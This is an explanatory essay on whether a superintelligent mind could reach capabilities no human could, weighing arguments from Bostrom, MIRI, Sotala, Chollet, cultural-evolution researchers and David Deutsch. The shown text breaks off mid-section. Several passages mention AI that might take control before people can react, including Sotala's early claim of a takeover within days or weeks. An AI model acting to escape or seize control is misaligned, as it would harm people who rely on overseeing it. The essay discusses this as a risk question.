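# Can greater intelligence reach capabilities no human could, and does faster learning compound?

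## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote much of the early literature on superintelligence, used the word in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), for a hypothetical machine of general ability that would be far better than even the most gifted people "in every significant cognitive domain". Programs have long outplayed the best people at single games, and current AI models exceed people at many other tasks. A harder question is whether a more intelligent mind could do things no human ever could, and whether faster learning would give it those abilities.

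Some writers on AI risk think so. In MIRI's *The Problem*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who study extinction risk from AI, begin their case with the sentence "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities." The fuller argument runs in four steps:

1. A more intelligent mind extracts more from each observation. It learns more than a person would from the same game, conversation or experiment.
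2. The knowledge it gains speeds up its later learning, so an early lead grows.
3. It therefore ends at a higher level of performance, instead of just arriving at the human level sooner.
4. Above the highest human level lie capabilities that no human has.

A reader can accept one step of the claim and doubt the next. For example, a machine might learn a card game from fewer hands than a person needs, but both might end up playing equally well because skill at the game has a limit.

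*Compounding* means that what a learner already knows makes its later learning faster. A *capability ceiling* is the highest level of performance a given kind of mind can reach at a task, however long it practises. *Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, points out that a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. In *Superintelligent*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky grades machine performance as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. Optimal means that nothing could do better, so a machine can be optimal at tic-tac-toe without being superhuman.

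In richer games, weaker players have trouble seeing the headroom because it consists of lessons they have never met. A chess player in the parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* reasons that the most important lessons come first, so a professional who has played three times as many games may be only 10% better at forking two pieces with a knight. That is plausible for repeated practice of one lesson, but it leaves out the lessons the player hasn't met.

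### Why the chain matters for risk

People cannot easily foresee, or defend against, abilities they lack. Arbital's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. A weaker player can therefore expect to lose without knowing exactly how.

In the encyclopedia, "strong" uncontainability means that an agent uses facts its opponents do not have. For example, people in the eleventh century who wanted a cool house might have thought of running river water through it, but they would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. People who lack such facts can plan defences only against the attacks they can imagine.

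How far and how fast abilities grow also affects which precautions make sense. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* contrasts AI that becomes powerful enough to take control before anyone can react with AI that develops over decades without getting substantially past the human level. The four steps alone do not imply catastrophe. The new abilities would also have to confer power, which superhuman chess ability does not, and the system's goals would have to conflict with human interests, a claim MIRI argues for separately.

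### Three meanings of "no human could reach"

The phrase can mean that a feat is *impossible in principle* for a human mind, whatever its time, memory or teaching. Responding to a signal within a millionth of a second is a clear case, because nerve cells are too slow. MIRI's researchers say modern transistors can switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons can fire. Nobody disputes such physical cases, but it is much less clear whether any purely intellectual task is impossible in the same sense. Chollet (2019) notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that people are excellent at navigation and shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to handle four or more. Four-dimensional packing may still be possible for humans in principle, because a person who cannot picture a four-dimensional shape can write down its coordinates and work out by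 arithmetic whether it fits.

Other feats are *impossible in practice*, because a human life is too short or a human memory too small. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that today's AI systems can already memorise large parts of the internet. A literate adult could learn any one of those pages by heart, but no adult could learn all of them.

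The strongest meaning is *impossible to understand even when shown*. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) gives the example of Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a move that human experts first took for a mistake. People could check that the program won, but to understand the move they would need to break it into a chain of steps, each small enough for a human mind to hold. For some strategies, no such chain may exist. Move 37 is weak evidence of this, since experts later came to see it as the decisive move.

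*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a better candidate, a pattern of activity inside a language model that marks a distinction for which researchers have no concept. Researchers might still find the pattern, measure when it occurs, and change the model's behaviour by altering it. The paper leaves open how far trained models contain such patterns. It distinguishes these patterns from ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can follow once somebody presents them.

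The air conditioner is an idea of that easier kind. According to *strong uncontainability*, even an exact blueprint would have meant nothing to earlier people until somebody explained how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity drives a compressor. After that explanation, they could have understood it. Whether people can understand an idea once it is explained matters a great deal to the claim that human minds have a fixed limit. It may matter little to a defender, because an explanation that arrives after the attack is no help.

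### Compared with whom?

Whether a result is superhuman depends on the standard of comparison. The lowest standard is one unaided person. Chollet lists multiplying ten-digit numbers among the tasks for which human working memory is too small, and a pocket calculator beats almost anyone who tries it mentally. The next standard is a person with tools, who can get the right answer slowly with pencil and paper.

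The highest standard is human civilisation over centuries. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) estimates that a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a particular brain, could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day if it ran a million times faster than the original. No individual could match that in a lifetime, with or without a library. But a thousand scholars do a thousand years of work every year, so they would have the same result within a year if the work could be divided among them. The emulation therefore exceeds what one person could do, but not what civilisation could. Many machines also learn from human writing, so part of what they achieve is owed to the centuries of work that produced that writing.

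What humans can do depends on the tools they have. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it. To rule this out, they limit the humans in their comparison to the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with that technology, and it must do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts' combined work is roughly the effort of an entire specialised research field. Bostrom's account of how machine intelligence might grow, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises for an online reading group, also places the human level well below the point where one system is as capable as all of civilisation.

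### Forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, describes each form and the kinds of task it suits.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. The million-fold emulation is one.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. It does best at work that its members can divide and do in parallel. Adding people helps less with a task like finding a fact on the internet. Ten ordinary people searching together find it only a little sooner than one, while a single person working at ten times normal speed finds it about ten times sooner. One participant in the reading group objected that the bar set by this definition rises as human groups improve. Another thought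 that humanity today is already "superintelligent" compared with any individual.

*Quality superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a *quality superintelligence* as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom explains it by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals. This form bears most directly on capabilities that no human could reach, since greater speed or more minds might only bring forward what people would have done anyway. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom suggested that better designs and learning algorithms might matter more than processing power and memory but be harder to predict.

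In the book, the three forms differ in what they can do directly, but each could eventually do what the others can by building them. A fast mind of human quality, for example, might spend its centuries of extra thinking time designing a mind of higher quality.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Bostrom's definitions compare what minds can do. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines intelligence by how a mind comes to be able to do it: the intelligence of a system is its efficiency in acquiring skills, over some range of tasks, relative to what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the tasks required it to generalise. Each task contributes roughly

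(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and Chollet averages the result over the range, giving more weight to tasks that people value more. The quantities below the line count information about the solution: what the learner had built in, and what was both relevant and new to it during practice. Generalisation difficulty runs from zero to one. It is the share of a good solution that neither practice nor built-in knowledge supplies. If a fast learner absorbs all it needs in the first ten steps of a course and a slow learner needs a hundred, the formula charges the slow learner for all hundred steps and the fast one for only ten.

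High skill therefore proves little about intelligence. Developers can produce it with unlimited training data or with knowledge they build in by hand, which Chollet calls "buying" skill. A program that beats every human at chess may have learned very inefficiently or not at all.

The definition also exposes a gap in the four-step chain, which needs a separate argument to get from faster learning to a higher capability ceiling. Chollet distinguishes a learner's efficiency from its "task-specific potential", the best skill it can reach after ideal training. A capability ceiling measures this potential, which can fall short of the best performance the task allows. An efficient learner may therefore have a lower ceiling than a wasteful one. Chollet sees no reason in advance to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, so the first step of the chain is open to machines.

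### Learning per observation and learning per hour

*Learning per observation*, also called sample efficiency, is how much a learner improves from one piece of data, one action or one experiment. *Learning per hour* is how much it improves in an hour, which can rise through greater speed or more parallel copies even if learning per observation stays the same.

Suppose one machine gains one unit of skill from each game and plays a thousand games an hour, while another gains ten units a game and plays ten games an hour. The first learns ten times as much per hour, but the second learns ten times as much per game. Now suppose the machines learn from field trials instead of games, and each gets only one trial, which takes a year. The first machine can no longer make up for learning less from each trial by running more of them, so the second learns ten times as much.

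Many impressive results concern how much a system learns per hour. MIRI's researchers cite AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, which started with no knowledge of Go and played far better than any human after three days, without access to human games. That is very fast, but it doesn't show how much the program learned from each game. Copying also increases learning per hour. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical AI systems can pool what they learn at high bandwidth, so a thousand copies can gather experience in parallel and share it.

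An AI can even exceed people on one of the two measures while falling short on the other. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* forecasts that when AI first matches people at AI research, it will think faster and run in more copies, but will generalise less well and learn less from each sample. The first step of the chain, which is about learning per observation, would not yet hold for such a system, even though it equalled human researchers. Genewein and colleagues note that the theory of an ideal learning agent, which no real computer could run, sets an upper limit on how much any intelligent system can learn from each observation.

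### The main positions

MIRI's researchers and Bostrom hold that human abilities are far below what is possible, so a better mind could greatly exceed them on most tasks that matter. Opponents who believe in *universality* hold that a human mind, given time and memory, can understand anything that any mind can, so machines can have an advantage only in speed and storage. A third group argues that the world sets the limit, because any mind would be stopped by physical law, slow experiments and *irreducible error*, the part of a prediction error that no forecaster can remove because the outcome is random or chaotic. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses the phrase "superintelligence is not omnipotence" for this view.

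## The case that minds can be far more capable than any human's

According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom's 2014 book acknowledges that nobody knows how intelligent a biological or artificial mind could become. Bostrom is still confident that artificial minds could far exceed people, because digital hardware and software would have advantages that brains lack. Other writers reach the same conclusion in different ways. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) argues mainly from human evolution. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, makes the case for general readers. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) starts from the psychology of expertise.

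Sotala asks how much better than people a machine could become at learning which actions best serve its goals when it has little data. Human experts do this partly by recognising patterns. Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein, about a firefighting lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a small fire. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't suspected was there. He put the decision down to extrasensory perception. Klein thinks experience had taught the lieutenant what to expect of a kitchen fire, so he noticed the mismatch before he could explain it.

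Experts also simulate unfamiliar situations, imagining step by step how events might unfold. Sotala thinks machines could become much better than people at both skills.

### What constrains a human brain

Sotala lists several physical constraints on brains. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. Brain tissue needs a lot of energy, about 20% of the body's total by Yudkowsky's figure. Neurons signal slowly. As a brain gains neurons, a growing share of its volume goes to the wiring between them, which leaves less for computation. The ion channels neurons use to produce signals are also unreliable.

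None of these constraints has anything to do with whether more intelligence would be useful, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out at exactly the point where childbirth and energy supply stopped brains from growing. Sotala expects sharply diminishing returns to set in somewhere, but sees no reason to expect them at the human level. He also raises the possibility that returns have been diminishing all along, but stayed just large enough for evolution to keep favouring more intelligence. A mind far above the human level could then exist and be only slightly more useful than a human one.

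Sotala takes the list from the Scientific American article *The Limits of Intelligence*, which reports that adding neurons or speeding up their signals would soon run into physical limits. These limits come from the noisy chemistry neurons use to communicate, and the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin traces them to thermodynamics. This is good evidence that brains could not get much better in those two ways. Thermodynamics limits machines too, but they don't have to communicate by the same chemistry.

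The birth canal is the weakest item on the list. Yudkowsky points out that some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Human brains apparently could have evolved to be larger, but they have not done so recently. A sceptic could take this as a sign that the drawbacks of extra intelligence had come to outweigh its benefits.

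Yudkowsky answers that whether a larger brain gives more ability is a separate question from whether more ability leads to more descendants. John von Neumann, the mathematician he uses as the standard example of extreme human intelligence, had one child. Natural selection could therefore have stopped favouring greater ability long before such ability stopped being useful in mathematics or engineering. This answer is reasonable, but it also weakens the original argument, because the fossil record cannot show whether the gains in ability or the gains in descendants levelled off.

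The comparison with machines is firmer. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom's list of hardware advantages includes signals between components that travel about two million times as fast as those between neurons, and room for far more components than fit in a skull. On the software side, developers could easily edit a digital mind without damaging it.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, roughly estimates how fast a machine could think. Even if it needed a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of a single nerve impulse, it could think about 10,000 times as fast as a person, because transistors are so much faster than neurons. The estimate covers only passing on an impulse. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists do not agree on how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron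 "choosing" whether to fire, but they would be surprised if that part needed many more sequential steps.

Speed may not be the most important difference. In 2013 Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more, and wrote that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences. But speed does allow longer chains of reasoning. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so a one-second judgement can contain at most about a hundred steps in sequence, however many neurons work side by side. In Yudkowsky's comparison, people talking without a pause for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would make about a trillion remarks, while an ordinary processor of 2013 could carry out a hundred times as many steps in a day. Each step is far simpler than a remark, but adding people would not make up the difference on a problem where every step depends on the one before.

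Yudkowsky also thinks that the brain's algorithms are poor. He cites the trouble people have with mental multiplication, and notes that chess players rely on visual systems that evolved to spot tigers. Early humans had no use for mental arithmetic, so failure at it is little evidence of how well the brain does what it evolved to do. But his point still applies to science and engineering, which are equally recent.

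### A brain four times the size of a chimpanzee's

Bostrom argued in 2009 that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, since their muscles and teeth are unexceptional. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. People do algebra and have landed on the Moon, while Bostrom's book notes that chimpanzees fall short of human abilities even after intensive training. If such a modest physical difference produced abilities that chimpanzees lack entirely, a similar difference might one day separate machines from people.

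In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence is not a single quantity, that more hardware does not always produce more of it, and that more of it does not always bring more power. They also accept that capabilities can plateau. But they note that animal intelligence is just as complicated, and that a clear gap still opened between humans and chimpanzees.

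The fourfold figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A cow's brain is more than a hundred times as large as a mouse's, but Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* notes that the cow is no smarter. Yudkowsky also says the ratio of human to chimpanzee brains "tells us very little", because most of the difference is almost certainly in the algorithms. Organ size can change quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an ape's brain had been enough to produce a human, evolution would have done it much sooner.

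Intelligence improved over some five million years, from early hominids to modern humans, without a hundredfold increase in brain size. This rules out the idea that every step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware.

Yudkowsky also argues that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile during human evolution. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do its existing work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Human brains grew instead. Economists call the same effect in markets the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may light so much more that their total spending on it rises.

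He adds that evolution did not need ten times as long for each successive improvement, as it might have if they had become drastically harder to find. He admits this is hard to quantify. The evidence also concerns the stretch between apes and humans, so applying it to minds above the human level requires assuming that the trend continues.

### Culture as a rival explanation

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, and Michael Muthukrishna, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) that human success comes from sharing information within communities and across generations. They call the view that individual brainpower explains it the "myth of the heroic brain". Most inventions recombine ideas already in circulation, which is why several people have often arrived at the same one independently, as happened with calculus, the telephone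 and natural selection.

A study by Winkler and colleagues of American patents from 1880 to 1940 found that counties with more people produced more innovations per person, and that the effect was greater where the population was more diverse. To check whether diversity itself mattered, Winkler's team compared people who had the same surname but lived in different counties. Those in the more diverse counties produced more patents.

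The pace of human progress fits this account. *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* notes that the high point of chimpanzee culture is using twigs to pull termites out of their mounds, just as it was ten thousand years ago. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in less time. Ten thousand years is a short time for brains to evolve, so most of this progress must have come from accumulated knowledge.

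*Book Review*, an essay on one of Henrich's books, goes further, suggesting that people without culturally acquired tools and ready-made solutions would not be much better than other primates at anything except learning from others. A well-known 2007 experiment supports this view. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about the physical world, but the children did better on social ones. The result shows which human abilities appear early, but it is weaker evidence about adults, since a child of that age has years of mental development ahead.

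Culture, however, requires minds that can absorb it. Yudkowsky has an imagined objector say that chimpanzees with devices that transfer skills directly from one brain to another would probably never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. Brains also play a large part in Henrich's own theory. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he describes the human capacity for culture as a specialised product of natural selection and says that genetic and cultural evolution have been entwined for more than a million years.

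Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a computer model of that process, in which brain size, length of childhood and the stock of useful knowledge increase together. Human ancestors gained about 56 billion neurons over roughly two million years. On this theory, the extra neurons evolved for learning from and teaching other people rather than for solving problems alone. The two camps therefore agree that the brain had to change but disagree about what the change was for.

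Even if the culture theory is entirely right, machines might surpass people by sharing what they know better. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of copies of Einstein that could pass complete skills to one another. He suggests that humans, who have to use speech and writing, may have achieved only 1% of what communication makes possible.

He also gives the counterargument that the step from passing on nothing to passing on 1% of what one knows might matter far more than all the later steps. Then a thousand minds that pass on 1% could outdo a hundred million that pass on nothing, but a thousand that pass on everything could not outdo a hundred million that pass on 1%. He responds with the example of the printing press, which only improved communication among people who already had speech and writing, yet seems to have benefited civilisation more than speech or writing did.

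Henrich and Muthukrishna report that a population can also be too closely connected. An early solution then spreads everywhere and improves quickly, while better approaches die out before anyone develops them. Their example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and largely disappeared after Ford's Model T arrived in 1908. New ideas also depend on differences between people. A million identical copies that instantly shared every thought would differ little, so their designers might need to make them diverse or keep some of them apart.

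The culture objection defeats the simplest version of the chimpanzee argument, in which a brain four times as large got humans to the Moon, because no single person could have built the rocket. Culture also explains another example from the supplement, the Spanish conquistadors, who used fairly small advantages in technology and strategy to overcome other societies. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that the two sides' brains did not differ much, so the conquistadors' advantages must have been cultural.

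Chimpanzees raised among human teachers still don't learn algebra, so teaching cannot make up for every difference between minds. This doesn't settle whether any mind could exceed humans the way humans exceed chimpanzees, and believers in universality say that none could.

### Working memory and mental simulation

According to Sotala, Klein estimated in 1999 that people's mental simulations are usually limited to about three causal factors and six transitions from one state to the next. Klein suspected that the limit comes from working memory, the small store in which a person holds ideas while thinking about them.

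One of Klein's cases shows how much an expert can do with only three factors. A professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. According to a passage quoted in an early draft of Sotala's paper, the professor expected unemployment to rise from less than 1% to perhaps 10% as the government shut unproductive industries. Much of the forecast was right, but unemployment rose more slowly than expected because the government was more cautious about closing plants than it had said it would be. Less expert forecasters named only two of the factors, did not simulate anything and relied mostly on their political leanings.

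A machine with a larger working memory could include the government's caution and hundreds of other factors in one simulation, and see how each affected the rest. If the forecast failed, it could find and correct the faulty assumption. Sotala notes that computer models already handle thousands or tens of thousands of variables, although combining different kinds of models flexibly would take much more memory and computing power. A larger working memory might also let a machine grasp ideas that one person can only understand in pieces, such as the full design of a modern airliner or operating system.

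Engineers build airliners despite the limit that Klein described. They make up for much of it by dividing the design among teams, writing down what they cannot remember and letting computers do the calculations. But people still have to decide what goes into a model and notice when two parts of it conflict. A conflict is easy to miss when nobody has both parts in mind at once, and this is where a larger working memory should help most.

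The Polish case also weakens Sotala's argument somewhat. If three well-chosen factors give a fairly accurate forecast, the next three hundred may add little. Sotala observes that large gains in prediction may not require many more variables. He thinks this favors machines, since modest improvements could then produce large gains. It could equally mean that choosing the right factors matters more than how many a mind can hold.

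Sotala points out that installing more computer memory would not by itself give a simulated human brain more working memory. Differences in working memory between people may come partly from how well they separate relevant information from irrelevant, which depends on how the brain is organised. The argument that a mind could have a much larger working memory therefore assumes that somebody can design a better organisation.

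### Gains among the most able people

If greater intelligence stopped being useful near the top of the human range, there would be less reason to expect much from minds beyond it. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth provides some evidence on whether it does. Its researchers identified more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people between 1972 and 1997 and have followed their lives since. Despite the study's name, many of them have more verbal than mathematical talent. Sotala takes figures from papers by Wai and colleagues (2005) and by Lubinski and Benbow (2006), which examine whether differences in ability within the top 1% of the population affect what people achieve. The papers divide members of two cohorts into quarters by ability. A further group contains people with a level of ability found in about one person in 10,000.

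| Group | Doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | about 1% | not given | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| One in 10,000 | not given | not given | 19% |

Even the lowest quarter of the top 1% did far better than the general population. Members of the highest quarter were about twice as likely as those in the lowest to hold a patent, and more than seven times as likely to have tenure at a leading university. The one-in-10,000 group was five times as likely as the lowest quarter to hold a patent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that ability stops mattering above a certain level.

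But degrees, jobs and patents measure success, which can exaggerate differences in ability. Leading universities have a limited number of posts, so a slight advantage may decide who gets one. A sevenfold difference in tenure therefore does not mean that ability differs as much. Exceptional children may also receive better teaching and more encouragement. Henrich and Muthukrishna would add that the same person appears more creative in a larger community, and talented students tend to end up in large communities of researchers.

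The study cannot reveal a capability ceiling either, because it only compares people with other people. It is good evidence that greater ability still brings benefits at the level of one person in 10,000, but it cannot show how far beyond that level the benefits continue.

Brain size explains little of the difference in ability between people. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, and Sotala cites an average of 0.4 from brain scans. Yudkowsky's figure could partly reflect childhood nutrition or disease. Von Neumann achieved far more than twice as much as an average scientist of his time, apparently without a brain twice the usual size. Yudkowsky concludes that other factors can greatly raise scientific productivity without a large increase in brain size. A machine might therefore become much more capable through better organisation, with little extra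 hardware. However, nobody knows what von Neumann's brain did differently, so designers cannot copy it.

### What Sotala expects of a more capable machine

Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits. He expects a superhuman mind to be more like an expert player of a complicated game than a mastermind whose plan covers every contingency. The expert cannot work out a winning strategy before the first move, but responds to each new position better than a novice does and usually wins. A machine that learned faster from new situations than its human opponents could beat them in the same way.

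The early draft of the paper ended with the claim that AI might take over within days or weeks. The introduction to the revised manuscript claims only that nobody can rule out AI developing significant real-world capabilities "in a relatively brief time". The evidence better supports this more cautious claim. The constraints on brains and the continuing gains among very able people make it likely that minds could surpass the best humans, but neither provides an estimate of how far or how quickly.

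## The case that humans can already understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, believes that no mind could exceed humans in the way humans exceed chimpanzees. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can explain anything any mind can. In his view, an artificial mind might think faster and remember more, but people could come to understand every idea it had. Deutsch does not predict that they will, since he thinks nothing guarantees progress or even the survival of civilisation.

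His argument for universality has five steps:

1. Any universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.
2. The human brain is a universal computer, so its hardware differs from that of other minds only in speed and memory.
3. People can make up for differences in speed and memory with tools.
4. People can create new explanations, with no fixed limit on what the explanations are about.
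5. So no mind could understand something that people could never understand.

The mathematician Alan Turing introduced the idea of a universal computer in 1936. He described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. One such machine can imitate all the others, because its tape can hold a description of another machine's rules as well as the data. A new task therefore requires only a new program. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch gave the example of a washing machine. Its electronics could once do nothing except run a washing machine, but manufacturers later found it cheaper to program a general-purpose chip.

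Deutsch thinks brains are general-purpose computers of this kind. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI would not be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch answered that every hardware limit comes down to speed or memory, and that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

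The writer Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, suggested that an alien might have no more success teaching people than a person would teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch replied that a chicken has too little memory and doesn't know how to learn a language, while people have extended their memories for thousands of years by writing things down. If the alien's knowledge filled a terabyte and a brain could hold only a hundred gigabytes, people could in principle enlarge the brain.

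The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some ideas might need a kind of brain that humans lack. In his answer to Patel, Deutsch imagines a person born without whatever part of the brain produces love. That part would exchange electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. He thinks the same would be true of a part that produced mathematical insight.

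A computer with no program does nothing, so the argument also needs a claim about software. Deutsch believes that people create explanations by guessing an answer, criticising it and replacing it with a better one. This process must be free to go anywhere, because solutions come from unexpected places. Nobody in 1900 would have looked to the uranium atom for a way to generate plenty of electricity by 2000. A mind limited to approved topics would eventually meet a problem whose solution lay outside them. In the book, Deutsch suggests that any truly general AI would be the same kind of explainer as a human, but he admits this is a guess.

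### Running a program and understanding it

Computer science strongly supports the claim about hardware, since nobody has found a physical process that computes something a universal machine could not. But that claim doesn't prove that humans can understand everything. Deutsch told Harris that a chimpanzee's brain could probably run a human mind if surgeons rearranged it at a very fine scale. If so, chimpanzees lack the right software, and teaching cannot supply it.

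A machine might have software that is better than human software in the same way. Universal hardware would then mean only that surgeons could rebuild a human brain to run that software, which would not help anyone with an ordinary brain. Deutsch can rule this out only if his claim about software is true, and he has no proof of it comparable to Turing's proof about machines.

Following the steps of a program is also different from understanding what it does. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Similarly, a very patient person could work through a chess program by hand and play better than any grandmaster without knowing why the moves were good.

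Deutsch points out to Patel that people can understand things they cannot calculate. For some mathematical functions, no procedure gives the answer for every input, yet mathematicians can work out many of their properties. If a law of physics contained such a function, people could understand the law but would be unable to make some predictions from it. This example supports Deutsch's case by showing that an explanation can be much smaller than the calculations it covers. But it also means that being able to run every program is poor evidence of being able to understand everything.

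Tools raise a similar difficulty. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A pencil stores results while a person does the reasoning. If a computer does the reasoning and prints only its conclusion, the person has a reliable answer but does not understand it. A review of Deutsch's book on the website Fourmilab even counts "intellectually transcendent" descendants among the tools people might build. By that standard, people can understand anything if they can build something that understands it. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence rules this out.

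### A more modest version

Some people who do not rely on Deutsch's full argument still think human minds are universal in a practical sense. They compare whole civilisations. Humans have built aircraft and rockets, which chimpanzees would never build however long they tried. Defenders of this view know of no useful task that a superintelligence could do but human civilisation could not do in the lifetime of the universe. To keep the comparison fair, they rule out humans building a human-level AI to help them.

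They accept that a superintelligence might think faster, remember more and follow many lines of thought at once. It might become an expert in every field and quickly solve problems that would take human mathematicians centuries. They claim only that the mathematicians would eventually solve those problems too.

Nobody can name a task that is forever beyond humanity, but this is weak evidence that no such task exists. Today's open problems in mathematics and physics may include some that humans would never solve, and nobody can reliably tell these from problems that only need more time. An idea might also be too large for human working memory, and so might never occur to anyone. Even a defender of the modest version can grant that a mind able to hold such ideas might differ in kind from a human mind.

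### An argument of a trillion steps

Suppose a proof has a trillion easy steps. A person who checked one step a second without sleeping would need about 32,000 years, so they could check the proof in principle but not within a lifetime. A computer that checks a billion steps a second would finish in 17 minutes.

People also make mistakes. Someone who made one mistake in every thousand steps would make about a billion in total. They could do each step nine times and accept the majority answer. If the mistakes were independent, the expected number of wrong steps would fall below one, but the work would now take about 285,000 years.

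Dividing the work helps if the proof is already written down, because a checker only has to see whether each line follows from earlier ones. A million people could check a trillion steps in about 12 days, although none of them would have followed the whole argument.

Deutsch accepts that such limits are real. He gives Patel the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. He says people could not solve many cases of it within the age of the universe. He thinks they lack the time and memory for these cases, not the ability to understand them.

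Critics reply that a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. Whether it does depends on the task. A person who worked a million times as fast could check the trillion-step proof in 12 days, while a person at normal speed would never finish. But extra speed helps much less with checking every route in the travelling salesman problem, because the number of routes grows extremely quickly with the number of cities. If a machine can just manage to check every route through 20 cities, one a million times as fast can manage only 24.

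A better method helps far more than extra speed. In 2006 researchers finished proving that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points. No realistic increase in speed would have let them do this by checking every route. Humans devised the method, so the case fits universality. But it also shows why a quality superintelligence could differ greatly from a speed superintelligence, even if both could run the same programs. By finding better methods, it could solve problems that a faster mind with poor methods would never finish.

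Deutsch's supporters could answer that nobody needs to follow a trillion steps, because a good explanation can replace a huge number of cases. Mathematicians often shorten arguments this way, but they cannot shorten every argument. If people could calculate a maximum length for the shortest proof of any provable statement of logic, a computer could determine whether any statement is provable by trying all proofs up to that length. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no general method can do this for every statement. Some fairly short statements therefore have only proofs that are too long for anyone to write down, at least under a fixed set of rules. New axioms can shorten some of these proofs, and nobody knows how many of the statements matter to science.

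### Finding an idea and following it

People may also be able to follow a theory they would never have found. Harris asks Deutsch to imagine that in 1850 a plague had killed everyone with an IQ above 100, and all the survivors' descendants had IQs of 100. Harris thinks these people would never have invented the computer, or even the idea of computation.

Deutsch rejects the premise because he regards IQ as a kind of knowledge that depends on culture. He adds that something like Harris's nightmare has already happened. For almost all of human existence, people were capable of science, but their cultures kept them from doing it.

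This reply protects universality but makes it much less useful for prediction. If people can be capable of a discovery and still fail to make it for tens of thousands of years, we can infer little from their capability about what they will discover in the next hundred. Deutsch wrote in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012) that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. A machine might have the same advantage over that person. Deutsch would still call both of them universal explainers, but the machine could produce theories that people would learn of only when it showed them.

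### Differences between people

Patel asks Deutsch whether all humans are universal, and cites a survey that put 21 to 24% of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. If these people cannot explain quantum computing, Patel asks, doesn't the theory fail?

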